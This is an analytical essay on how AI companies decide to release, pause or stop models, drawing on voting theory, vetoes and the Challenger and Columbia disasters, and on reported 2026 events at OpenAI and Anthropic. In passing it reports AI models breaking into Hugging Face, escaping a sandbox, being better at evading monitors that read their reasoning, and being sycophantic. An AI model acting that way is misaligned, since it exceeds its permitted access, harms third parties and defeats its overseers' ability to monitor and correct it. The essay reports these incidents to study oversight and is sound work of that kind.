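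The new rule makes it harder for popularity to outweigh a serious fault. But it also makes behaviour a separate condition for release, which is the structure that produces a discursive dilemma. A doubt about the model's personality was previously one consideration among several. Now a panel could approve the model's safety by one majority and its behaviour by another, even though most members thought it had failed on one or the other.

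When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it went back to the March version. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included the March version, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Withdrawing only the April version was consistent if the March one was much less sycophantic, but outsiders would need comparable scores for the two to check.

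### Two approved reports and no overall judgment

A company can end up using reason-based voting without choosing to. Suppose one meeting approves the Capabilities Report, another approves the Safeguards Report, and the company treats the two approvals as a sign-off. Reviewer A accepts both reports, Reviewer B doubts that the tests found everything the model can do, and Reviewer C doubts the filters. Each report passes by two votes to one. Two of the three reviewers think the residual risk is too high, but neither meeting asks them about it.

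The same thing can happen when everyone agrees. Suppose the company requires its reviewers to be at least 85% sure of a conclusion before they approve it, and all of them are 90% sure of each report. They would all approve both reports. But if mistakes in the two reports are independent, the chance that both are right is only 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so they would all refuse the release if someone asked them about it. With five reports, even 95% confidence in each would leave only a 77% chance that all five were right.

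Specialists may also rely on each other's conclusions. If a safeguards team reads that a model is poor at hacking, it has little reason to build strong defences against hacking. Its report may be sound given that assumption, but the team may be unable to tell that the assumption is wrong. For a similar reason, OpenAI did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI's formal process includes an overall judgment, because the chief executive or a delegate has to accept or refuse the residual risk. It isn't public whether that person reconsiders the whole case or mainly checks that the Safety Advisory Group has approved the individual parts.

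The GPT-4o update shows that evaluating a combined model also requires the right tests. The update combined several training changes that had each "looked beneficial individually", and OpenAI thinks they may together have caused the model's sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

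## Vetoes, defaults and deadlock

A company can stop a panel from contradicting itself by requiring everyone to agree, but such a panel will often fail to decide anything. A panel is in *deadlock* when no proposal for change gets the approvals it needs. The default, such as holding an unreleased model or leaving a system running, then applies without anyone having argued for it.

### How each veto protects the default

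The standard theory of vetoes comes from political science. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a *veto player* as a person or group that has to agree before the status quo can change. In Greece, only parliament has to agree to pass a law, whereas in the United States the House, the Senate and the president all do, unless two-thirds of both chambers override the president.

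A change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of changes that can pass, but never enlarge it.

Suppose a company plans to hold a model for another 12 weeks, and each team prefers whichever delay is closer to its ideal:

| Team | Ideal delay | Delays it prefers to 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 2 weeks | Anything under 12 |
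| Safeguards | 8 weeks | Between 4 and 12 |
| Security | 11 weeks | Between 10 and 12 |

If only the product team has a veto, the company can choose any delay shorter than the planned 12 weeks. If the safeguards team also has one, the delay has to be longer than four weeks. Adding a veto for security raises that limit to 10 weeks. If a fourth team with a veto wanted 13 weeks, it would refuse any delay shorter than 12 weeks and product would refuse any longer one, so the delay would stay at 12 weeks.

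The distance between veto players' preferences matters as well as the number of players. A team that wanted nine weeks would accept anything between six and 12, which includes everything security would accept, so giving that team a veto would change nothing. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". If none of them makes mistakes, five reviewers who want the same thing are no harder to satisfy than one.

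Removing vetoes makes change easier. Tsebelis gives the example of the European Community, where governments in practice decided by unanimity until the Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. But governments that agree to give up their vetoes probably want the changes already, so the new rule may not be the only cause.

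A veto also covers only one route to a decision. When French president François Mitterrand refused to sign his government's ordinances, the government's majority in parliament reintroduced the measures as ordinary bills, which he couldn't block. Similarly, a product team that can't get a release approved might ask for wider internal use, if different people approve that.

Vetoes make change difficult, and Tsebelis thinks whether that is good or bad depends on whether one likes the status quo. This is the central issue for an AI company, because the status quo changes on the day the system starts running.

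### The same rule before and after launch

Suppose three reviewers judge each model independently. Each wrongly objects to 5% of safe models and wrongly passes 30% of unsafe ones. The results depend heavily on how many of them have to approve a release:

| Approvals needed | Safe models held back | Unsafe models released |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 21.6% |
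| Any one | 0.01% | 65.7% |

Under unanimity, a safe model passes only if none of the three reviewers objects (a probability of 0.95³, or 85.7%). An unsafe model passes only if all three miss the danger (0.3³, or 2.7%).

Now suppose the system is already running and the same three people must all agree to stop it. An unsafe system stops only if all three recognise the danger, which has a probability of 0.7³, or 34.3%. The other 65.7% of unsafe systems keep running, the same figure as in the bottom row of the table, because one person's approval is enough to continue.

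With the same reviewers and the same unanimity rule, an unsafe system is about 24 times as likely to get past review when everyone must agree to stop it as when everyone must agree to release it. Adding reviewers widens the gap. With ten, requiring unanimity to release holds back 40% of safe models and lets through almost no unsafe ones, while requiring unanimity to stop leaves 97% of unsafe systems running. Someone who writes "major safety decisions require the agreement of all teams" may believe they are being cautious in both cases.

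Regular reviews reduce the problem. If the reviewers made independent judgments every month, they would stop an unsafe system after about three reviews on average. But people who missed a danger in March will often miss it again in April, and three months can be a long time for a dangerous system to run.

Letting any single objection stop a running system also creates a high risk of wrongful stops. With the same error rates and monthly reviews, a perfectly safe service would have only about a 16% chance of getting through a year without one. A company might accept that risk for a training run but not for a service that hospitals use.

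A rule that makes stopping the default, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms, also depends on a working mechanism to carry it out. In the sandbox escape of September 2026, the automatic stop failed.

### How many approvals to require

Economists have studied the same trade-off in organisations that accept or reject projects. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared a *hierarchy*, in which two reviewers must both approve a project, with a *polyarchy*, in which either can approve it and a project rejected by one goes to the other. Hierarchies reject more good projects than polyarchies but accept fewer bad ones.

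The two organisations reach different decisions only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on how likely a disputed model is to be unsafe. With the error rates above, two reviewers split on 9.5% of safe models and 42% of unsafe ones. If 95 of every 100 models are safe, about nine safe models and two unsafe ones get a split vote. Nearly one in five disputed models is unsafe, compared with one in twenty overall. Requiring both approvals is better if wrongly releasing a model is more than about 4.3 times as bad as wrongly holding one.

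Unanimity is harder to justify with three reviewers. For every 100 models reviewed, requiring unanimous approval would hold back about 13 more safe models than majority voting would, and catch about one more unsafe one. It is worthwhile only if a wrong release is at least about 14 times as bad as a wrong hold.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of any size. Majority voting is best if reviewers approve bad projects as often as they reject good ones and the average project would break even. The case for requiring more agreement is stronger if the average project would lose money and reviewers approve bad projects more often than they reject good ones. As a committee grows, the best number of required approvals usually rises, but by less than the number of people added. A company that keeps adding reviewers and insists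 on unanimity may therefore be stricter than it intended.

Organisations can also combine the two structures. Suppose a company has two pairs of reviewers and releases a model if both members of either pair approve. If each reviewer alone would again hold back 5% of safe models and release 30% of unsafe ones, the company would hold back only 1% of safe models and release 17% of unsafe ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of this kind could in theory eliminate mistakes, and that only the cost prevents it.

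Their reviewers all want the same thing and disagree only because they make mistakes. Tsebelis's veto players disagree because they have different goals, and his model leaves out mistakes. Members of a real panel disagree for both reasons, and an outsider can't easily tell whether someone who objects has seen a danger that others missed or tolerates less risk.

### When everyone reads the same report

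In Sah and Stiglitz's model, reviewers also make their mistakes independently and tell each other only "yes" or "no", whereas reviewers in an AI company mostly read the same documents.

Suppose the report leaves out the decisive test for 20% of unsafe models, and all three reviewers pass those models. For the other 80%, each reviewer independently misses the danger 12.5% of the time. Each reviewer still passes 30% of unsafe models overall (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so their individual records look the same as before. But requiring unanimity would let through 20.2% of unsafe models instead of 2.7%, and adding reviewers could not bring that below 20%.

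Shared evidence instead improves a unanimous vote to stop, which leaves 46.4% of unsafe systems running rather than 65.7% because the reviewers agree more often. The two rules now perform more similarly, but mostly because the release review has become much worse. For that review, adding one person who runs a different test may help more than adding several vetoes.

### The Challenger launch decision

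People can also reverse a default during a meeting without noticing. This seems to have happened the evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched on 28 January 1986. A seal failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart soon after take-off, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from testimony. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had heard that temperatures at the launch site would fall into the twenties Fahrenheit. Cold hardens the rubber O-rings that seal the boosters' joints and makes them slower to seal. On the coldest flight so far, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C), soot had got past some of them. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F.

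At first the contractor's recommendation not to launch worked as a veto. George Hardy, a senior official at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. NASA normally required contractors to certify that their equipment was ready, so an unresolved doubt should have delayed the launch.

Marshall's managers challenged the evidence with some justification, because soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold couldn't be the whole explanation. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked.

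Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept objecting until they realised nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision, and told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves. Thiokol came back on the line, described the data as inconclusive and recommended launching.

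Over the course of the evening, inconclusive data stopped being a reason to delay the launch. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that night it had tried to prove that the motor wouldn't work, and had failed. He realised only days later that the roles had switched. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that the task had been hopeless. Thiokol couldn't have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them didn't.

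The reversed burden of proof may not fully explain why Thiokol's managers changed their position. They also relied on tests in which rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed, and Mason said Marshall's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. The Commission concluded that management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Later accounts have relied mostly on the Commission's evidence, so their agreement with its conclusion adds little support for it.

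The Commission's own remark about the burden of proof concerned a different contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter. On launch morning, Rockwell told NASA that it couldn't give an assurance that it was safe to fly with so much ice on the pad. NASA's managers didn't take this as a "no". The Commission also found Rockwell's position ambiguous, and the ice turned out to have no part in the accident. Even so, the Commission thought that NASA seemed to want proof that the launch was unsafe. If the default really is to hold, a contractor that says it can't assure safety is refusing to approve the launch.

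Managers also took silence as agreement. After Thiokol changed its recommendation, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning Marshall's director understood that the position was unanimous, and the officials with authority over the launch never heard about the argument. People often go along with an otherwise unanimous decision to avoid being the one who blocks it, so requiring unanimity gives less protection than you would expect from the numbers above.

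The testers who thought GPT-4o "felt" slightly off in 2025 were in a position a little like Boisjoly's. A doubt that nobody can quantify will delay a release only if the people who want to release have to justify doing so.

### Letting leaders act without their advisers

A company can end any deadlock by allowing its leaders to decide without the people who disagree. OpenAI's leadership can do this, and the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

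There is a reasonable case for letting a leader decide without the advisers' agreement. If advisers had a veto, one very cautious adviser could hold back a safe model indefinitely, or refuse to agree until the company gave them something unrelated. Holding back a model isn't always the safe choice, since the new model might fix a fault in the version people are already using. If a leader has to wait for advice before shutting down a running system, the system keeps running in the meantime. Having one person decide also makes it clearer afterwards who was responsible.

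The company's error rates depend on how its leader handles disagreement among the reviewers. Suppose the chief executive follows the three reviewers when they are unanimous and otherwise judges the model personally, making independent mistakes at the same rates as they do. The company would then hold back 0.7% of safe models and release 21.6% of unsafe ones, the same as under majority voting. If the chief executive instead releases every model on which the reviewers are split, the company releases 65.7% of unsafe models, compared with 2.7% when all three reviewers must approve a release.

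A chief executive with a launch date and impatient investors may well be closer to the second case. Advisers who expect to lose may also soften their advice, so the power can weaken the check even if nobody uses it. OpenAI's board safety committee can still delay a release, just as NASA's senior officials could have postponed the launch, but it can only act on objections that reach it.

A leader has a better case for acting alone to stop something than to release it, because a mistaken stop usually causes a delay, while a mistaken release may be impossible to undo.

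### Why a long pause is hard

Raymond Arnold argued in 2023 that a company that plans to develop AI in stages, pausing whenever the next stage looks unsafe, can pause with one decision but needs continual effort to stay paused.

The company first has to notice that it should pause, and the signs may be subtle and very inconvenient. Once it pauses, its managers have idle teams. Telling people to do nothing demoralises them. If they are left to find their own work, they may keep making the model more capable. Finding them other work takes time that managers need to think about the danger. Staff may worry about losing their jobs, and researchers who disagree with the pause can leave and continue the same work at a competitor.

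Arnold thought companies would fail at this unless they made it one of their top three priorities and began years in advance. He admitted he couldn't fully prove such a strong claim, which he based largely on his own experience of trying to change how organisations behave. He also cited a hospital group that had spent eight years reducing serious accidents, though he wasn't sure he believed its figures.

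Some of the people who replied were more pessimistic. One argued that an organisation can have only one top priority, and that anything in second place loses whenever the two conflict. Arnold partly agreed, but thought a small leadership team could manage a few priorities even if it could communicate only one to its staff. Another thought the problem was fairly easy to correct, because a company mainly needs a careful plan for when and how to stop. A third doubted that companies would do any of this without regulation, since strong internal safety practices in other industries tend to exist where governments require them.

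Others questioned Arnold's comparisons with hospitals, nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which mostly repeat known operations. Makers of computer chips and self-driving cars build new things, as AI companies do, and often have a separate, larger team look for faults. Senior leaders then decide whether to deploy, wait or deploy a reduced version. Someone else suggested letting any employee stop unsafe work, as some industries do. Arnold liked the idea but thought AI companies were several steps away from it.

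A plan for stopping is useful but probably easier to write than to follow. One reply described highly trained staff in a high-security virus laboratory who put off replacing the filters in their protective suits, apparently because nothing had gone wrong so far. Each uneventful week makes it easier to continue, and people can't tell whether a pause prevented an accident or was unnecessary.

### The pauses of 2026

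OpenAI paused training twice within two months. On 18 August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity had underscored the growing risks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

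The second pause lasted eleven days and followed the sandbox escape in September. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*, which dates the escape to 2 September instead of 20 September.

OpenAI resumed training under tighter conditions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company had set AI agents to attack its own training environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI patched software, tightened network restrictions and cut off internet access during frontier training. It intends to keep that access blocked until it considers its safeguards adequate, so training again continues by default while internet access is on hold.

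"Adequate" leaves a lot to the company's judgment. UA.News reports that on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. No company can wait until a system has no undiscovered weaknesses, but without a more precise condition for restarting, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI met its standard or adjusted it to fit the work it had finished.

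Business Standard and UA.News attribute the September decisions to the company, not to a particular person or committee, so it is unclear from their accounts whether the same people ordered the pause and approved the restart. If they were different people, the second group could have reversed the first group's decision without persuading them.

Anthropic, which had disclosed similar incidents with its own models, announced on 31 August that it had also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The pause was narrower than OpenAI's in September but seems to have lasted longer. Anthropic's scaling policy permits such a pause but doesn't require it.

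These pauses show that large AI companies can stop important work for days or weeks, even in a race. OpenAI also found other uses for its resources, which partly answers Arnold's worry about idle teams. But his argument was mainly about indefinite pauses, and researchers who expect to be training models again within a month have little reason to resign.

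## Changes in who decides and in the standard applied

In most of the examples so far, the reviewers and rules stay the same from one decision to the next. Real companies change both, and either change can reverse a decision even when nobody has learned anything new about the model.

### How two departures can release a model

*Factional drift* is a change in a group's decisions caused by a change in who takes part or who is allied with whom, not by new evidence. Suppose nine reviewers differ only in how much risk they accept. The strictest accepts a 1% chance of serious harm, the next strictest 2%, and so on up to 9%. All nine judge a model's risk to be 6%. The four reviewers who accept 6% or more vote to release it, the other five vote against, and the company holds it back.

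The two strictest reviewers then leave, and the company doesn't replace them. When the remaining seven review the same model again, no one has changed their mind, but the four who vote for release are now a majority.

A panel like this decides as its median member would, and the median limit has risen from 5% to 6%. Losing any two of the five opponents, not just the two strictest, would have had the same effect. If two of the nine members left at random, the chance that both were opponents would be 10 in 36, or 28%. But random departures would be just as likely to turn a narrow release into a hold, so they make a panel less predictable without making it more lenient. A panel becomes steadily more lenient only if cautious members leave more often than others, or if their replacements are less cautious.

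The choice of replacements can affect the median more than the departures do. If the company fills the two seats with people whose limits are 8% and 9%, the median rises to 7%, but if it finds two people as strict as those who left, the median stays where it was before they left. OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so it could change the group's median without anyone resigning.

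Alliances can have the same effect without any change in membership. Suppose the reviewer with the 5% limit runs the security team and needs computing power that the product team controls. If the reviewer agrees to vote for release in exchange for that computing power, the original nine reviewers release the model by five votes to four.

### Coalitions, exit and voice

James March's 1962 article "The Business Firm as a Political Coalition" describes a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and bargain over what the firm will pursue, with the executive as a kind of political broker. Economists had usually treated a firm as if it had a single goal, such as profit. On March's view, a firm's goals can change whenever the coalition's membership does.

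In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that firms rarely settle their internal conflicts and instead reach what they called a *quasi-resolution of conflict*. Each department works on its own part of the problem, and the firm accepts any plan that meets every department's minimum demands. If two goals still clash, the firm pursues one and then the other. A manufacturer that wants both smooth production and satisfied customers may favour production for a while and then customers.

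OpenAI alternated between holding back and releasing models from August to November 2026. This looks somewhat like a company attending to safety and growth in turn, which is probably how Cyert and March would see it. But each decision also followed particular test results or incidents, so a company with one fixed goal might have made the same decisions.

Their theory does give a reason to watch who leaves. If departments have only reached a truce, the policy they agreed on depends on each continuing to press its demands. A safeguards team that loses its most persistent members may start accepting plans it would have refused before, even though the written policy is the same.

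Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain who is likely to leave. People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Hirschman noticed that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its most effective critics. His starting example was the Nigerian railway, which improved little after its most demanding customers switched to trucks. A safety researcher who can easily find work elsewhere is in a similar position to those customers.

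Dissenters who stay in their jobs may still have little influence. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Their colleagues came to expect the dissent and could discount it in advance.

Employees can also press for caution by resigning and speaking out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly warned that AI might wipe out humanity. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the idea of "pacing" frontier research, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. His resignation may have encouraged more caution than another year inside the company would have, though the timing doesn't prove that it influenced either leader.

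### Teams that OpenAI has closed or merged

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work repeatedly. It disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied long-term threats from AI, after about a year, and dissolved its AGI Readiness team a few months later. In February 2026 it closed Mission Alignment, according to The Indian Express' *After superalignment and AGI Readiness, OpenAI shutters the mission alignment team*. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), it merged safety and research under a new vice president in July, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety, left. OpenAI also reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team that month, though this is disputed. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) linked the reported move to a wider restructuring.

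Closing Mission Alignment probably had little effect on which models passed review. The team explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and OpenAI called it a support function whose work continues elsewhere. The merger of safety and research could affect sign-offs much more. Safety staff who work alongside researchers may hear about problems earlier. But when one executive answers for both research progress and safety, that person can settle a disagreement before it reaches the Safety Advisory Group.

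Some changes have been toward more caution. The Indian Express notes that Sam Altman led the Safety and Security Committee when OpenAI created it. OpenAI later made it an independent board committee, which has delayed several models.

In a letter of 29 October 2026, twenty House Democrats wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the lawmakers were citing the New York Times. On the day of the letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, run on a replay of the incident, had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI built those monitors with hindsight, so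 the replay can't establish what better monitoring would have caught at the time, but it does suggest that the employees were right to worry about monitoring.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026.

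Some of the background is undisputed. On 1 September, the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned several employees and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times reports that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

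The three deny leaking anything. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving details or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni had been promoting an agreement among companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets from what he shared. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove that access. By her account, quoted in Financial Express, she opened a sensitive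 message by mistake and told the executive immediately.

OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust that went beyond anything described in the three researchers' public letter. In a statement of 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They also praised the three for their work and their willingness to challenge ideas. The company declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She added that OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself.

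Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish what it found on an employee's phone, as thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, acknowledges, so its silence is only weak evidence against it. The two accounts may also conflict less than they seem to. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes the researchers' claim that they acted "within the working norms of the time", while OpenAI says there were clear policies. These can both be true if the researchers followed common practice but broke a written rule that nobody had been enforcing. It would help to know what the policy required in August and what happened to other employees who had talked to outsiders in the same way.

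The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to withdraw from outside auditing. It has not withdrawn so far. It was still finalising contracts with assessors on 9 October and has since signed agreements with METR and three other groups. The researchers also feared that colleagues would stop speaking up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, but one would expect people to be afraid after watching a security guard walk a colleague out.

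### What would show an effect on decisions

A departure doesn't by itself show that a company now decides differently, because the people who remain may hold the same views. Wang was one of almost 1,400 signatories of a petition for slower AI development, who by her rough guess made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. There is no public sign that she, Korbak or Balesni sat on the Safety Advisory Group or had a formal say in any release. If their dismissal affects sign-offs, it will probably be because staff gather less evidence and raise fewer objections.

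Better evidence would include:

- who sat on the advisory group before and after the changes, and what each person recommended
- how former and current members judge the same old files when they work separately
- how many concerns staff raised each month, and how often a concern changed a decision
- what test results the company required of similar models before and after

OpenAI's recent record is mixed. In the months after it merged safety with research, it paused training twice and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions are surprising for a company whose cautious faction had just lost, although serious incidents had made caution harder to avoid. After the dismissals, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, the kind of problem Korbak and Balesni had been fighting over. This sequence is consistent with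 factional drift, but also with a company that had expanded its monitoring and judged the remaining fault acceptable.

Some of the missing records may eventually come out in court. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. No court has tested the allegations. Even if Bonta proves them, they would describe the company's culture in 2026, and we would need to compare it with an earlier year to find drift.

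### Three ways for a standard to move

The same panel can also reach a different answer because it applies a different standard. This can happen in three ways:

- *Open revision*: the company publishes a new rule and says that it replaces the old one.
- *Conditional relaxation*: the rule itself states in advance when the company may loosen it.
- *Silent drift*: the text stays the same, but people gradually accept things they once would have refused.

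A change in the standard is easiest to check when the company publishes it. When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research. OpenAI recorded both changes in the document and gave its reasons. An outsider comparing a model from 2024 with one from 2026 can therefore tell that the company assessed them against different lists of risks, even if they think the revision was a mistake.

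### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, consisted of *if-then commitments*. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place. Many readers took this to mean the company would stop on its own if it couldn't provide them. Version 3.0 removed that implied promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the change. The company's tests had often proved too ambiguous to show whether a model's risks were low or high, governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and one company alone might be unable to achieve the highest safeguards. On the last point, it cites a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors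 from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The announcement doesn't mention pausing, but it does include a new public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as non-binding.

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, was more direct and called the move away from unilateral pausing the revision's biggest change. He helped invent such policies in 2023 and said a voluntary pause had never been one of their main aims. In his experience, the old policy worked when it set a target that was hard but reachable. It pushed many departments to make the models robust against people seeking help with weapons, which he doubts they would otherwise have achieved. The policy worked badly when the target was out of reach. Anthropic's leaders thought the company might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the matching security standard in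 that time without stopping, perhaps for years. A company in that position has a strong incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed the threshold.

The staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same month, somewhat supports this last argument, because Anthropic followed up only on the answers that pointed towards more risk. This selective follow-up illustrates the incentive but does not prove that it changed the result.

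Karnofsky also argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would make the company look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but he didn't trust anyone to define those circumstances in advance.

Critics replied that a commitment isn't a promise if it can be withdrawn when it becomes hard to keep. One of them recalled more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding, comparing it to Odysseus tied to the mast. He argued that if Anthropic had meant to hold back only as long as others did, it could have written that. Another said that people had chosen careers because of the commitment. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but had seen few specific examples. He expected any completely new kind of policy to change fundamentally.

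Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but his account of the incentives is still plausible. The critics are more convincing about the harm the change does. When a company gives up a commitment just before it would become painful to keep, outsiders will reasonably give less weight to its remaining commitments. Anthropic did at least announce the new rules before it needed them, so it is clear which standard applies to a model released in March 2026.

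### OpenAI's competitor clause

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements for a kind of capability if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then lower the requirements only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

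The condition about overall risk is stricter than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people ask OpenAI's model for help with a weapon. Its filter stops 99% of them, and everyone it refuses then tries a rival's equally capable model, whose filter stops 80%. OpenAI's model helps 10 people and the rival's helps 198, for a total of 208. If OpenAI relaxes its filter so that it stops only 81%, its model helps 190 people and the rival's helps 162, for a total of 352. The total would stay the same only if the rival's model blocked nobody and everyone OpenAI refused went on to use it. In practice, some people would give up after the first refusal, so OpenAI's stronger filter would stop them altogether.

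The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly undercutting each other. But both could still weaken their safeguards in response to a third company, and the word "meaningfully" leaves room for several small increases in risk. Five changes that each raise the risk by 2% raise it by more than 10% in total.

A competitor's behaviour can also affect a decision without anyone invoking the clause. OpenAI asks its Safety Advisory Group to consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. If the group thinks rivals have already made a danger common, it could accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary review. This might still become public, because OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major deployments, but it isn't clear that the clause's duty to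 announce a lower standard would apply.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause so far. It is also rewriting the framework, so the conditions may change.

### Foam strikes on the space shuttle

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described silent drift in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of NASA before the 1986 accident, and called it the *normalization of deviance*. Engineers notice something that the design doesn't allow, study it and decide that it is tolerable. They then treat what they have tolerated as normal and judge the next problem against it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or concealing anything, and in Vaughan's account the people involved were mostly following their procedures.

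NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board drew on Vaughan's work to explain why NASA had kept flying with a problem it knew about.

NASA's original requirements didn't allow the tank to shed debris like this. But on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris damaged so many heat-resistant tiles that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing the shuttle for flight if they had known this would happen. Foam came off on more than 80% of the 79 missions for which the Board had usable images. As the shuttles kept returning safely, NASA increasingly treated the damage as something to repair between flights.

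In October 2002, a large piece of foam from a ramp near the front of a space shuttle's external tank hit part of a booster. NASA had formally classed earlier known losses from that ramp as in-flight anomalies. This time it only told the tank's engineers to find the cause, and it let their deadline slip until after Columbia's next mission, when foam from the same ramp hit the shuttle's wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the damage, and managers asked them to show why they needed any. As before the Challenger launch, engineers had to prove that something was unsafe.

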